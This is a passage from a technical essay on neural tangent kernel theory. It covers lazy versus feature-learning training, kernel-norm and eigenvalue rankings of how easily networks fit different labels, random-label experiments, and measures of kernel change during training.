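Even with a large α, a network may drift away from its linearisation if training goes on for long enough. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, worked out when this happens for the squared loss. Let R₀ be the initial loss and L the maximum rate at which the gradients of the unscaled model change. After training time T, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most

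6 · L · R₀ · T/α.

The earlier bound by Chizat and colleagues grew with T². If all the constants are 1 and α is 10,000, the old bound guarantees a good approximation up to times of order 100, and the new one up to order 10,000. Apart from the constant, no better general bound is possible. Boix-Adserà and Littwin prove this using a model much like the one above, which has a single weight and an output with a linear and a quadratic term.

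Their bound applies to slow, incomplete training like that of the lazy image classifiers, because it doesn't require a well-conditioned kernel. It does require gradient flow and a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. For a smooth network with one hidden layer in the NTK parametrisation, the width takes the place of α², so doubling the training time that the guarantee covers requires four times as many neurons.

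A simpler inequality from the same paper relates distance to training time, whether or not the network is lazy. Under gradient flow, the displacement after time T is at most √(T·R₀)/α, where R₀ is the initial loss. Reaching weights at a distance d from the start therefore takes a training time of at least α²d²/R₀. With α = 1, an initial loss of 5 and a minimal distance of 10, this time is at least 20. For very small steps, dividing it by the learning rate gives a minimum step count.

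### Cross-entropy has no finite endpoint

The results so far mostly concern the squared loss, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. The network produces a number called a logit for each class, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−z)),

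where z is the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the other. The loss is about 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10. It never reaches zero, so if a network can get every training label right, it can always lower its loss further by making its logits more extreme. There are no best weights at any finite distance.

This breaks the lazy-training proof at the step that bounds how far the weights move. For a single example and a kernel value of 1, z rises at a rate of about e^(−z) once it is large, so it grows like log t. The speed of the weights falls like 1/t instead of exponentially. The integral of 1/t over all of training is infinite, so the weights never stop moving away from their starting values.

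In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues saw some logits keep growing late in training. If the network and its linearisation had already drifted apart by then, the gap between them grew much larger. Later work, which Plenk and colleagues build on, showed that the tangent kernel itself can diverge.

Plenk and colleagues prove that either regularisation or label smoothing restores the lazy regime in a wide enough network. Their regularisation adds a penalty of (β/2)·‖w − w₀‖² to the loss. Gradient flow never raises the total, so the displacement can't exceed √(2C₀/β), where C₀ is the initial loss. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% for the correct class with, say, 90% for that class and 10% for the other. The loss is then lowest at z = log 9, or about 2.2, so the weights no longer have to grow without bound. In both cases, the gap between the network's outputs and those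 of its linearised version (after removing any shift common to all the logits, which softmax ignores) stays of order 1/√n throughout training, up to a power of log n.

In a network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, the kernel diverged with ordinary labels. With label smoothing it converged, but only after moving noticeably from its starting value. With β = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network.

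For cross-entropy without either change, the final displacement depends on when the experimenter stops the run, which is another reason to stop at the first update that passes the test. Regularisation gives the run a finite endpoint, but it penalises distance directly, so the measured displacement also depends on β.

### Any labels, within a small distance

In the lazy-training proof, the labels matter only through their effect on the initial error. If every target is either 1 or −1, the initial error is below the same limit for all 2^N ways of labelling N examples, so each labelling has a solution within the same radius of the starting weights. This is possible because the network has far more weights than examples and can correct its output on one example without disturbing the others.

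Chizat and colleagues have a version of this result that uses the output scale α instead of width. Suppose the initial output is zero and, for any small change in the training outputs, some small change in the weights produces it. Then gradient flow fits any given targets once α is large enough, and the weights move a distance of order 1/α.

Given 1,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of teapots, a wide enough network can learn to label them all correctly, to swap the two labels, or to reproduce the results of 1,000 coin flips. In each case, the weight vector moves by a tiny fraction of its starting length. If "already present" meant "within a short distance of the starting weights", every possible way of labelling the photographs would be present in the random network.

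The trivialisation problem therefore returns, and it is harder to dismiss than it was for pruning, where the sceptic could object that a good mask may exist without gradient descent ever finding it. Lazy training adjusts the weights of the intact network, and the proof shows that gradient descent does find a fit close to their starting values.

The result holds only for a fixed set of examples and a network wide enough for that set, and it concerns fitting those examples, not recognising new ones. A test on new photographs would exclude labels assigned by coin flip, which leave nothing to generalize, but it wouldn't exclude swapping the labels "dog" and "teapot", since that rule is as regular as the correct one. In a lazy network with an initial output of zero, swapping the two labels reverses the direction in which the weights move, so the two rules lie at exactly the same distance from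 the starting weights. That seems right for a random network, since nothing in its starting weights favours one name for a dog over another.

Comparisons between behaviours are still informative. Suppose that a lazy network fits the correct labels at a distance of 0.001 from its starting weights and coin-flip labels at 0.003. Multiplying the network's output by ten reduces these distances to 0.0001 and 0.0003. The absolute distances therefore mean little, but the coin-flip labels are still three times as far away. The tangent kernel determines such ratios through a quantity called the kernel norm.

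### Tickets in the tangent space

The forum sceptic who doubted that random networks contain dog detectors also had a proposal for what to put in their place. Training still picks out a winning lottery ticket, but the tickets are no longer subnetworks. They are the functions of the form

f(x; w₀) + g(x) · Δw,

one for each possible change Δw in the weights. Together these functions make up the tangent space of the initial network. Each training example gives one linear equation for Δw, and each weight is one unknown. Large networks have many more unknowns than equations, so many tickets fit the data and training ends up with one of them.

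One objection in the discussion was that the initial gradient does not point towards such a solution. If a dataset has 100 copies of one example and a single copy of another, the first gradient step mostly improves the fit to the common one. The reply was that the proposal is about where training ends up, not how quickly it gets there. Gradient descent usually needs many steps to solve a set of linear equations, while Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, could in principle solve them in one. A ticket can therefore be in the tangent space and still take many gradient steps to reach.

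For lazy networks this is a better account than the one based on subnetworks, because it describes the intact network. But it fails to show which behaviours are already present, in the same way that a small distance does. When the kernel is well-conditioned, the tangent space contains a function that fits any labels, including ones that call dogs teapots or are chosen by coin flips. Being in the tangent space therefore can't distinguish a latent behaviour from an arbitrary one, though the size of Δw might.

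The proposal also assumes that the linear picture describes real training. Its author said that linearised networks generally do somewhat worse than the originals, though not by a lot, and that most of the comparisons used fairly easy problems. The gap of about 28 percentage points for the widened VGG-11 is hard to call small, but it isn't a clean test of the proposal because the lazy network still misclassified 39% of its training images. In the time available, linearised training may have fallen well short of the best function in the tangent space.

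The author also admits that the linear picture cannot explain feature learning, which is a more serious problem for claims about dog detectors. It cannot do so because, in the limit of infinite width, the function that each hidden neuron computes doesn't change during training. A lazy network can learn to recognise dogs only by adding up many tiny changes in its weights. If a neuron responds to dogs after training but did not before, the network has left the lazy regime.

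## Ranking behaviours in the lazy regime by kernel norm and eigenvalue

A lazy network can fit any labels without moving far from its starting weights, but some labels require a larger weight change than others. The tangent kernel at the starting weights determines the size of this change and the number of gradient descent steps needed for each set of labels. One can therefore compute both before training and use them to rank behaviours.

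### The smallest weight change for a given output change

Suppose a behaviour requires the outputs on N training examples to change by r₁, r₂, …, r_N, and let r stand for the whole list. If the initial output is zero, r is just the list of labels. A weight change Δw in the linearised network changes the output on example xᵢ by g(xᵢ) · Δw, so the behaviour needs

g(xᵢ) · Δw = rᵢ for every i.

With more weights than examples, many different Δw satisfy these equations. Each of them splits into a weighted sum of the gradients g(x₁), …, g(x_N) and a part at right angles to all of them. The part at right angles adds length but doesn't change any training output, so the shortest solution leaves it out and has the form

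Δw = c₁·g(x₁) + … + c_N·g(x_N).

Substituting this into the equations gives Kc = r, because the entries of K are the products g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ). So c = K⁻¹r, where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K, and the squared length of Δw is cᵀKc = rᵀK⁻¹r. The minimal distance in the linearised network is therefore

√(rᵀK⁻¹r),

which is the kernel norm of r.

Gradient descent on the linearised network ends at this closest solution. Every step adds a weighted sum of the gradients g(xᵢ), so the total change is also a weighted sum of them, and only one such sum fits all the examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used this argument to show that SGD on a linear model, started from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit the data. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du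 and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which only the hidden weights train. If the network is wide enough and its starting weights are small enough, its displacement exceeds the kernel norm by at most a small amount.

### Fast and slow modes

An eigenvector of K, or mode, is a pattern of output changes over the training examples that K multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue, without altering its shape. Any r is a sum of N modes at right angles to one another. If pᵢ is the amount of mode i in r, and λᵢ is its eigenvalue, then

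rᵀK⁻¹r = p₁²/λ₁ + p₂²/λ₂ + … + p_N²/λ_N.

The modes also train independently. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error in mode i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate, so after T steps the fraction left is

(1 − ηλᵢ)^T.

The error shrinks only if ηλᵢ is below 2, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for every mode.

For example, a linear network might have two weights and two training examples. Output A is its output on the first example, which changes at a rate of 1 with the first weight and does not depend on the second. Output B is its output on the second example, which changes at a rate of 0.1 with the second weight and does not depend on the first. The kernel so has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. Both outputs start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

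| Behaviour | Eigenvalue | Distance to an exact fit | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise output A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| Raise output B to 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 4,603 |

A run that stops at 1% error has covered 99% of the distance, so its displacement is 0.99 for A and 9.9 for B.

Output B responds to its weight only a tenth as strongly as output A does, so its weight has to move ten times as far. The weight also moves a tenth as fast for the same error, because the gradient of the loss is the error multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the weight. Going ten times as far at a tenth of the speed takes about 100 times as long. In general, an output change of size 1 in a mode with eigenvalue λ takes a distance of 1/√λ and a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/λ. The ratio of steps in the table is 105 instead of 100 because a learning rate of 0.1 is fairly large for output A. At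 0.01, the outputs take 459 and 46,050 steps, a ratio of 100.3.

Most behaviours mix several modes, so distance and steps can rank them differently. Suppose the network also has an output C with an eigenvalue of 0.1. Raising C to 1 requires moving a distance of 3.2, and the error falls to 10% of its initial size in 230 steps and to 1% in 459. A mixed behaviour that raises A to 1 and B to 0.1 has a distance of √2, or about 1.4. Its error falls to 10% in 35 steps but takes about 2,300 to reach 1%. The mixed behaviour is closer than C and reaches 10% sooner, but it takes five times as many steps to reach 1% because its small share of B trains slowly.

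### Which ratios survive a change of scale

Multiplying all the network's outputs by α multiplies the kernel by α². It also divides every distance by α, as in the earlier comparison of correct and coin-flip labels, so B stays ten times as far away as A.

The step counts stay the same only if the experimenter adjusts the learning rate. At α = 10 the larger eigenvalue is 100, and the old learning rate of 0.1 makes ηλ equal to 10, so training diverges. Dividing the learning rate by α² restores the counts to exactly 44 and 4,603. For other learning rates, the ratio of the two counts stays close to 100 as long as ηλ is small for both modes.

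Rescaling only some of the outputs changes both ratios. If the experimenter multiplies output B alone by ten and still asks for a value of 1, A and B require the same distance and the same number of steps. Asking for an output of 2 instead of 1 doubles the distance but does not affect the number of steps needed to reach 1% of the initial error. A fair comparison of distances therefore needs two behaviours whose output changes are equally large, such as two sets of labels that are all 1 or −1. The ratio of their distances then can't exceed the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

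### Labels that follow the inputs cost less

In the network of Arora and colleagues, the kernel has a simple form once the hidden layer is very wide. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ (in radians), the entry is

K(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ) / (2π).

The kernel entry for a photograph with itself is 0.5, and for two similar photographs 10 degrees apart it is about 0.465. The kernel for this pair has an eigenvalue of 0.965 for the mode in which both outputs change by the same amount, and 0.035 for the mode in which they change by opposite amounts. Fitting the label 1 to both photographs moves the weights 1.4 from initialization, while fitting labels of 1 and −1 moves them 7.6 and needs about 28 times as many gradient steps. If the photographs were 90 degrees apart, fitting either pair of labels would move the weights a distance of 2.

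Labels therefore cost little when similar inputs share a label. Labels assigned by coin flip often separate near-duplicates, which makes them expensive.

Most labellings also have a large kernel norm, and a short calculation for this kernel limits how many can have a small one. Let y be a list of N labels, each 1 or −1.

1. Averaged over all 2^N labellings, yᵀKy equals N/2, because the terms for pairs of different examples cancel and each example contributes its own kernel entry of 1/2.
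2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives N² ≤ (yᵀKy) · (yᵀK⁻¹y). A labelling within distance B of the start therefore has yᵀKy of at least N²/B².
3. Since yᵀKy is never negative and averages N/2, at most a fraction B²/(2N) of labellings can reach that value.

With 10,000 training images, at most 0.5% of labellings lie within a distance of 10. This partly answers the trivialisation problem. Every labelling lies within some fixed radius of a wide random network, but for most labellings that radius isn't small compared with √N.

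Some regular rules can be learned within a fixed radius of initialization, however many examples there are. Arora and colleagues prove this for labels of the form (β · x)^p, where β is a fixed list of numbers and p is 1 or any even number. The distance is at most 3p·‖β‖^p. It is also bounded for sums of such functions, so the result covers many smooth functions of the input.

### Experiments with correct and random labels

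The experiments that made random labels a standard comparison came before this theory. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. A small Inception image network with about 1.6 million weights still learned the random label of every training image. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes, compared with 85.75% after training on the correct labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of nearly 1.3 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

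Training slowed as more labels were corrupted, but Zhang and colleagues report that random labels increased training time "only by a small constant factor". They concluded that what makes networks easy to train must differ from what makes them generalize. If they are right, a small step count is weak evidence that the network favours a behaviour. One exception was AlexNet, another image network, which fitted the correct labels when trained with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) but failed to converge on random labels with the same penalty.

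Arora and colleagues set out to explain the slowdown. They proved that, in a wide enough network with small starting weights, the remaining error after T steps is very close to

√[(1 − ηλ₁)^(2T)·p₁² + … + (1 − ηλ_N)^(2T)·p_N²],

where pᵢ is now the amount of mode i in the labels. The kernel and the labels thus predict the whole training curve.

The experiment used two datasets, one of 10,000 training images from the first two classes of CIFAR-10 and one of 10,000 images from two classes of handwritten digits. The hidden weights of a network with 10,000 hidden neurons were trained by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and all the images in every step. The kernel's eigenvalues fell off quickly. Correct labels lay mostly in the modes with the largest eigenvalues and trained fastest. Random labels spread almost evenly over all the modes and trained more slowly. A third set of labels,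 built from the mode with the smallest eigenvalue, trained extremely slowly. The order was the same on both datasets. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because it requires a width that grows with the seventh power of the number of examples, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 images before any other factors. The agreement is therefore evidence that the prediction holds at widths far below those the proof requires.

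The same work challenges the separation of training from generalization that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Up to a small correction, the expected error on new examples is at most

√(2·yᵀK⁻¹y / N),

which is the kernel norm multiplied by √(2/N). As Arora and colleagues randomised a larger share of the labels, this bound and the measured error rose together. In their networks, then, labels that lie far from initialization also generalize badly. The bound on its own only tells us something when it is below 1, which for 10,000 examples means a kernel norm below about 71. By the calculation above, at most a quarter of all labellings meet that condition.

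The kernel norm cannot rank behaviours across different kernels. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method to find the smallest-norm exact fit to a set of handwritten digits. On raw pixels, the norm was about 220 and the error on new digits was 1.2%. After a fixed transformation of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved to 0.6%.

Two other details from the same experiments give mixed evidence on whether the kernel account applies to ordinary networks. The small Inception network started to fit random labels sooner on random pixels than on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are farther apart and so easier to label arbitrarily, which agrees with the calculation for two photographs 90 degrees apart. But on real photographs with random labels, the loss stayed high for a while before it fell quickly. In a lazy network trained with small steps, the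 loss falls fastest at the beginning, so the delay suggests that this network was not lazy.

### How distance varies with width and dataset size

In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter measured displacement from initialization in ordinary networks with four hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, they trained with cross-entropy until the correct output exceeded every other output by at least 10 for at least 99% of the digits. This margin gives training a finite endpoint, which cross-entropy otherwise lacks.

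The distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the networks got wider, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. It grew with the number of training examples N, typically as N^0.25 to N^0.4 when the labels were correct, so ten times as many examples made it 1.8 to 2.5 times as large. The growth with N was steeper when the labels were noisier. The kernel calculation above is consistent with this, since the distance that most coin-flip labellings require grows at least as fast as √N, or by a factor of at least 3.2 for ten times as many examples. The agreement is suggestive at best, because the networks in these experiments were deeper than the one in the calculation and nobody showed that they were lazy.

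The runs with noisy labels stopped at about 10% of the initial loss, whereas some of the runs with correct labels continued to about 1%. In a lazy network, the error left after stopping early is mostly in slow modes, which need the largest weight changes. The noisy-label runs may therefore underestimate how far from initialization the network must move to fit random labels.

Nagarajan and Kolter left open why training keeps the distance small and whether a small distance is enough to explain generalization. For a lazy network, the argument about sums of gradients explains why the distance is small. In 2021, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* still listed both questions as open for deep networks in general.

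### Later measurements of modes and learning times

In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured how much of the correct labels lies in slow modes. They used two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged over 500 batches of 100 images. Except in the few fastest modes, the squared amount p² was roughly proportional to λ². A mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another's therefore has a p² about 10,000 times smaller, and it adds about 100 times less to the squared distance, which is a sum of terms p²/λ. Random labels spread evenly over the modes, so with them the slower mode would add 100 times more.

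Their explanation extends the case of two similar photographs. If labels vary smoothly with inputs, the labels of two examples separated by a small angle differ by a similarly small amount. Only this difference lies in the slow mode, and its square is negligible. The explanation depends on the assumption that similar inputs have similar labels, which coin-flip labels violate.

Marreddy and Liu also measured the network's error, meaning its output minus the label. For the error, p² was proportional to λ instead of λ², probably because the error includes the network's random initial output. Each slow mode then adds about the same amount to the squared distance. Part of the displacement in an ordinary run may therefore come from cancelling the initial output, which is unrelated to the behaviour. Starting with outputs close to zero, as Arora and colleagues did, avoids this extra displacement.

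*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tested the rule that learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. A lazy network with 8,192 hidden neurons was trained to remove a fixed level of noise from 128 random points, as diffusion models do. To memorise individual points, the network has to learn functions concentrated around each one, and these have small eigenvalues. Memorisation began when the training loss and the loss on new data separated, and the time to reach this point varied with the noise level as the eigenvalues predicted. A network set up to learn features memorised on a timescale consistent with the rule, so the rule may be useful outside the lazy regime in some cases.

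### What a low cost reflects

Since the starting kernel of a very wide network hardly depends on the random draw of its weights, one can compute it for the network of Arora and colleagues from the angles between the inputs, without creating a network at all. If the correct labels for 1,000 photographs of dogs and teapots have a low kernel norm, they have the same low norm for practically every wide random network of that design. This can't be evidence that one particular network contains a dog detector. It shows that the architecture suits the photographs and their labels. (A pretrained network is different, because its kernel also depends on its earlier training.)

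The role of the architecture is clearest in a model with no hidden neurons. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) fits curves with a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each degree. With the polynomials' usual scaling, the eigenvalue for degree n is proportional to 1/(2n + 1). A polynomial of degree 10 needs a weight about 4.6 times as large as a constant of the same average size, and about 21 times as many steps. Rescaling each polynomial can make all the eigenvalues equal. The model can then still express the same curves, but it no longer favours the simpler ones.

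The choice of inputs can make a behaviour unreachable. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) train only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. In a network with one hidden layer, the kernel entry for two inputs is then proportional to the number of neurons that are active on both. If two inputs activate the same neurons, every training step changes their outputs by the same amount until some neuron switches on or off. Labels that require the difference between those outputs to change therefore have an infinite kernel norm.

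The kernel norm also covers only the examples in r. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels gave substantially different outputs on new images, depending on their initialization. If a behaviour includes what the network does on new photographs, r should include them too.

Random labels are an imperfect control because a network can learn something useful about the images even when the labels are meaningless. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training an image network on random labels sometimes made later training on fresh images easier and sometimes harder. The difficulty of fitting random labels can therefore reflect some of the same learning as the difficulty of fitting correct ones.

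A ranking based on the starting kernel becomes less reliable as the kernel changes. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) trained BERT-small, a small language model, to classify 1,024 movie reviews as positive or negative, and found that the kernel's alignment with the labels rose during training. With VGG-11 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a larger learning rate moved more of the labels into the fastest modes, so the starting kernel would probably overestimate how long such labels take to learn. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), training on correct labels left a network's inner layers with low rank, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of what their weights did, while random labels produced a much higher rank. A kernel fixed at the start of training cannot represent that difference, because the difference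 arises from changes in the layers during training.

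## Feature learning: when the network does not stay near its starting function

Most networks in practice are not lazy, and their features change during training. In this feature-learning, or rich, regime, the tangent kernel also changes, so the starting kernel no longer predicts how far the weights will move or how many steps training will take. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still argue about what counts as feature learning. At a minimum, the network's hidden activations on a given input must change from their starting values.

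### Output scale and width

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, looked for the boundary between the two regimes. They subtracted the starting output from a network with h neurons per layer, multiplied the result by a factor α, and varied both numbers. The regime turned out to depend on α√h, for reasons they explain with a rough argument:

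1. In the NTK parametrisation, the network's output responds to the input of any one hidden neuron at a rate of about 1/√h.
2. They divide the loss by α², as Chizat and colleagues did, so lazy training takes about the same time at any α. Gradient descent then changes each neuron's input at a speed of about 1/(α√h).
3. A neuron's input therefore needs a time of about α√h to change noticeably. If α√h is much larger than 1, training ends long before that. If it is much smaller than 1, the neurons change before the network has fitted its data.

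In their main experiment, they trained networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 small pictures of clothes into two groups, varying α over 11 orders of magnitude. The curves of test error against α differed with the width h, but nearly coincided when plotted against α√h. Widening a network at a fixed α therefore makes it lazier, and α has to shrink in proportion to 1/√h to prevent this.

In the feature-learning regime, the time for the loss to halve was proportional to α√h. This time falls with the output scale α only because the loss was divided by α². On the undivided loss, the weights follow the same path at α² times the speed, so the time is proportional to √h/α, which grows as α shrinks. A step count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the loss.

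Feature learning did not always give better results. Fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime on images of clothes, digits and letters, and on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did better on CIFAR-10 when it learned features. A fully connected network also did better with feature learning on digits that Geiger and colleagues had compressed to ten numbers each. The large gap that Chizat and colleagues found between lazy and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 came from convolutional networks, so it may not hold for other designs.

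### Initialization scale

Multiplying all the starting weights by α has much the same effect as multiplying the output. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out exactly for a small model. Its output is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ².

The p's and q's are the trainable weights. They all start at α, so the starting output is zero.

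Suppose the only training example has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and a target of 2. Many choices of β fit it, including (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0). Gradient flow from a large α ends very close to (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. From a tiny α, it ends close to (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and ignores the second input. If the correct rule uses only r of the d inputs, gradient flow needs on the order of r·log d examples to find it from a small α, and on the order of d from a large one.

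The same thing happens in ordinary networks. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, using a scale α to vary the size of the starting weights. Every network fitted all of its training images. The error on new digits was about 1.4% when α was at most 2, and about 2.4% when α was 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%, so the networks with large starting weights did little better than one whose hidden layer never changed. The standard initialization, α = 1, was just outside the lazy regime.

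They also tested whether gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting weights, as it does in a lazy network. This matters for any measure based on distance. In their model, gradient flow and the closest exact fit agree when α is very large or very small, but differ in between. As α shrinks, the closest exact fit approaches the sparse solution much sooner than gradient flow does. So outside the lazy regime, a run can end farther from its starting weights than an exact fit requires, even with infinitely small steps.

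Width matters here too. In another experiment, a model had to fill in 40 missing entries of a 10 × 10 table in which each entry was the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The model was a product of two matrices with an inner width of k. When α²k was well below 1, it recovered the pattern. When α²k was well above 1, it fitted the 60 known entries and left the missing ones at their random starting values.

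### Very wide networks that learn features

An infinitely wide network can learn features instead of training lazily, as Yang and Hu (2020) show in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They consider every scheme in which the multiplier on each layer, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate are powers of the width. As width increases, some schemes make the outputs grow without bound and others stop the function from changing at all. Every remaining scheme leads to either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, but not both.

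Standard networks belong to the second group in this limit, because their learning rate has to shrink like 1/width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu propose a different scheme, the maximal update parametrization, in which every layer changes as much as it can without the outputs blowing up. They tried it on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. In the lazy limit, the numbers for American cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning network, cities and states separated into two groups, more clearly as width increased. (The size of a weight update and how strongly it can stretch a layer's inputs are different quantities, but *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) shows that they stay proportional as width grows.)

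In the lazy limit, pretraining leaves the features in the last hidden layer essentially the same as in the random network, so it can't produce features that make a later task easier. In any feature-learning limit, the network's output at initialization is exactly zero on every input, so its starting outputs can't make some behaviours closer to it than others.

The theorem applies when training time stays fixed while the width grows. Standard networks of ordinary width can still learn features, and many do. Lavie and colleagues write in their review that the regime depends on initialization scale, learning rate and width together.

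### Measuring how much the kernel changes

The most direct way to identify a network's regime is to compare its tangent kernel before and after training. Geiger and colleagues divided the size of the difference between the two kernels by the size of the starting kernel. In the lazy regime, this relative change scaled as 1/(α√h). It reached about 1 at the boundary between the regimes, and in the feature-learning regime it grew roughly as (α√h)^(−1.3) as α√h decreased.

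Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used a measure that ignores the kernel's overall size. They treat two kernels as long lists of numbers and define the kernel distance as

1 − (sum of products of matching entries) / (length of one list × length of the other).

It is 0 if one kernel is a multiple of the other, and 1 if the two lists are at right angles.

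These measures can disagree about the same network. The two-weight network with output u·v·x has the kernel (u² + v²)·xx′. If both weights grow from 0.1 to 1, every entry of the kernel becomes 100 times larger. The relative change is 99, far into the feature-learning regime, but the kernel distance is 0. The network now trains much faster, but it has gained no new way to distinguish between inputs.

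Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of ResNet-20, a standard image network, over 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed quickly for two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, nearly constant speed. The slowdown also appeared at a constant learning rate, so the usual practice of lowering the rate late in training did not cause it.

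To find out whether the early change was useful, they trained a network normally for a while, linearised it at its current weights, and continued training the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs reduced the error on new images to at most a third of what it was when they linearised at initialization. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as training normally for all 200. The kernel a few epochs into training was therefore much better suited to the task than the kernel at initialization.

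The early epochs also determined roughly where training would end. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on differently ordered batches. There was a barrier of high error on the straight line between the copies' final weights if the network was copied very early, but not if it was copied after two or three epochs. The linearisation was inaccurate during this early period even at a very low learning rate, so large steps can't fully explain why it failed.

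Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, examined the slower period more closely, using three image networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. They took the kernel at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 as a reference point and measured the kernel's distance from it as training continued. In each case, the distance rose at first and then stayed almost constant. They call this the cone effect, because the kernel seems to keep moving within a narrow cone of directions. A kernel can therefore move at a steady speed for a long time without getting much farther from the reference point.

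The kernel's continued motion still helps. In a run of 10,000 steps, switching to linearised training later generally gave better accuracy on new images, even when the switch came after step 2,000. Zhou and colleagues present this as a correction to the earlier work, which they read as saying that networks become lazy in the second phase. But Fort and colleagues had also reported that the kernel kept moving and improving, so the disagreement is smaller than that suggests. Zhou and colleagues also include a counterexample to the two-phase pattern, in which the kernel kept changing throughout training with no clear division into phases. They do not know what causes the difference.

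### A product of two weights

The two-weight network is also the simplest case in which steps and distance come apart. Fix the input at 1, so that the output is f = uv, and let the target be 1 and the loss (f − 1)²/2. If u and v start equal and positive, they stay equal, and gradient flow gives

rate of change of u = (1 − f)·u, and so rate of change of f = 2f·(1 − f).

The second equation describes an S-shaped curve. While f is small, it grows exponentially, and it slows down as it approaches 1. The time to get from f₀ to 0.5 is

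½ · log((1 − f₀)/f₀).

The displacement is √2 · (√0.5 − √f₀). Because u and v stay equal, the weights move in a straight line to the nearest point where f = 0.5, so the displacement, path length and minimal distance are all the same.

The table compares two starting points. The last two columns give what the kernel at the start would predict if the network were lazy.

| Starting output | Time to reach 0.5 | Displacement | Time predicted from the starting kernel | Distance predicted from the starting kernel |
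|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 34 | 3.5 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 347,000 | 354 |

The run with the smaller starting output takes three times as long, although its distance is only about 16% greater. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two runs take about 230 and 690 steps. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting output adds 1.15 units of time, while the distance never exceeds 1.

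The predictions from the starting kernel are far too high because the kernel, which equals 2f here, grows with the output. For the smaller initialization, the kernel is half a million times larger by the time f reaches 0.5. Ranking behaviours by their kernel norm at initialization would therefore make this one look extremely remote, although its true distance is 1.

At u = v = 0, the gradient is zero, so a network that starts there never moves. This point is a saddle, meaning that the loss is flat there but falls in some directions and rises in others. The behaviour f = 0.5 is exactly 1 away, but no number of gradient steps will reach it. Woodworth and colleagues point out that a small initialization may be necessary for good performance on new inputs, but it also puts the network close to a saddle that it may take a long time to leave.

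### Why training stalls and then speeds up

In the run that starts at 0.000001, the output takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.01 and then only 2.3 more to reach 0.5. The loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 over the first two-thirds of the run, then drops suddenly. The nearly flat stretch is called a plateau, and the weights cover only about 14% of their total distance during it.

Plateaus get much longer when more weights multiply together. With three equal weights and an output of uvw, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square while the output is small. The output then takes 3.8 units of time to reach 0.5 if it starts at 0.01, and 99 if it starts at 0.000001. The time increases 26-fold, while the distance from initialization rises from 1.00 to 1.36.

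A network that learns several things at once may go through several plateaus. Simon and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Saxe and others on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. With suitable data and starting weights, training splits into separate modes, each following its own S-shaped curve. The more strongly a mode links inputs and outputs, the sooner the network learns it.

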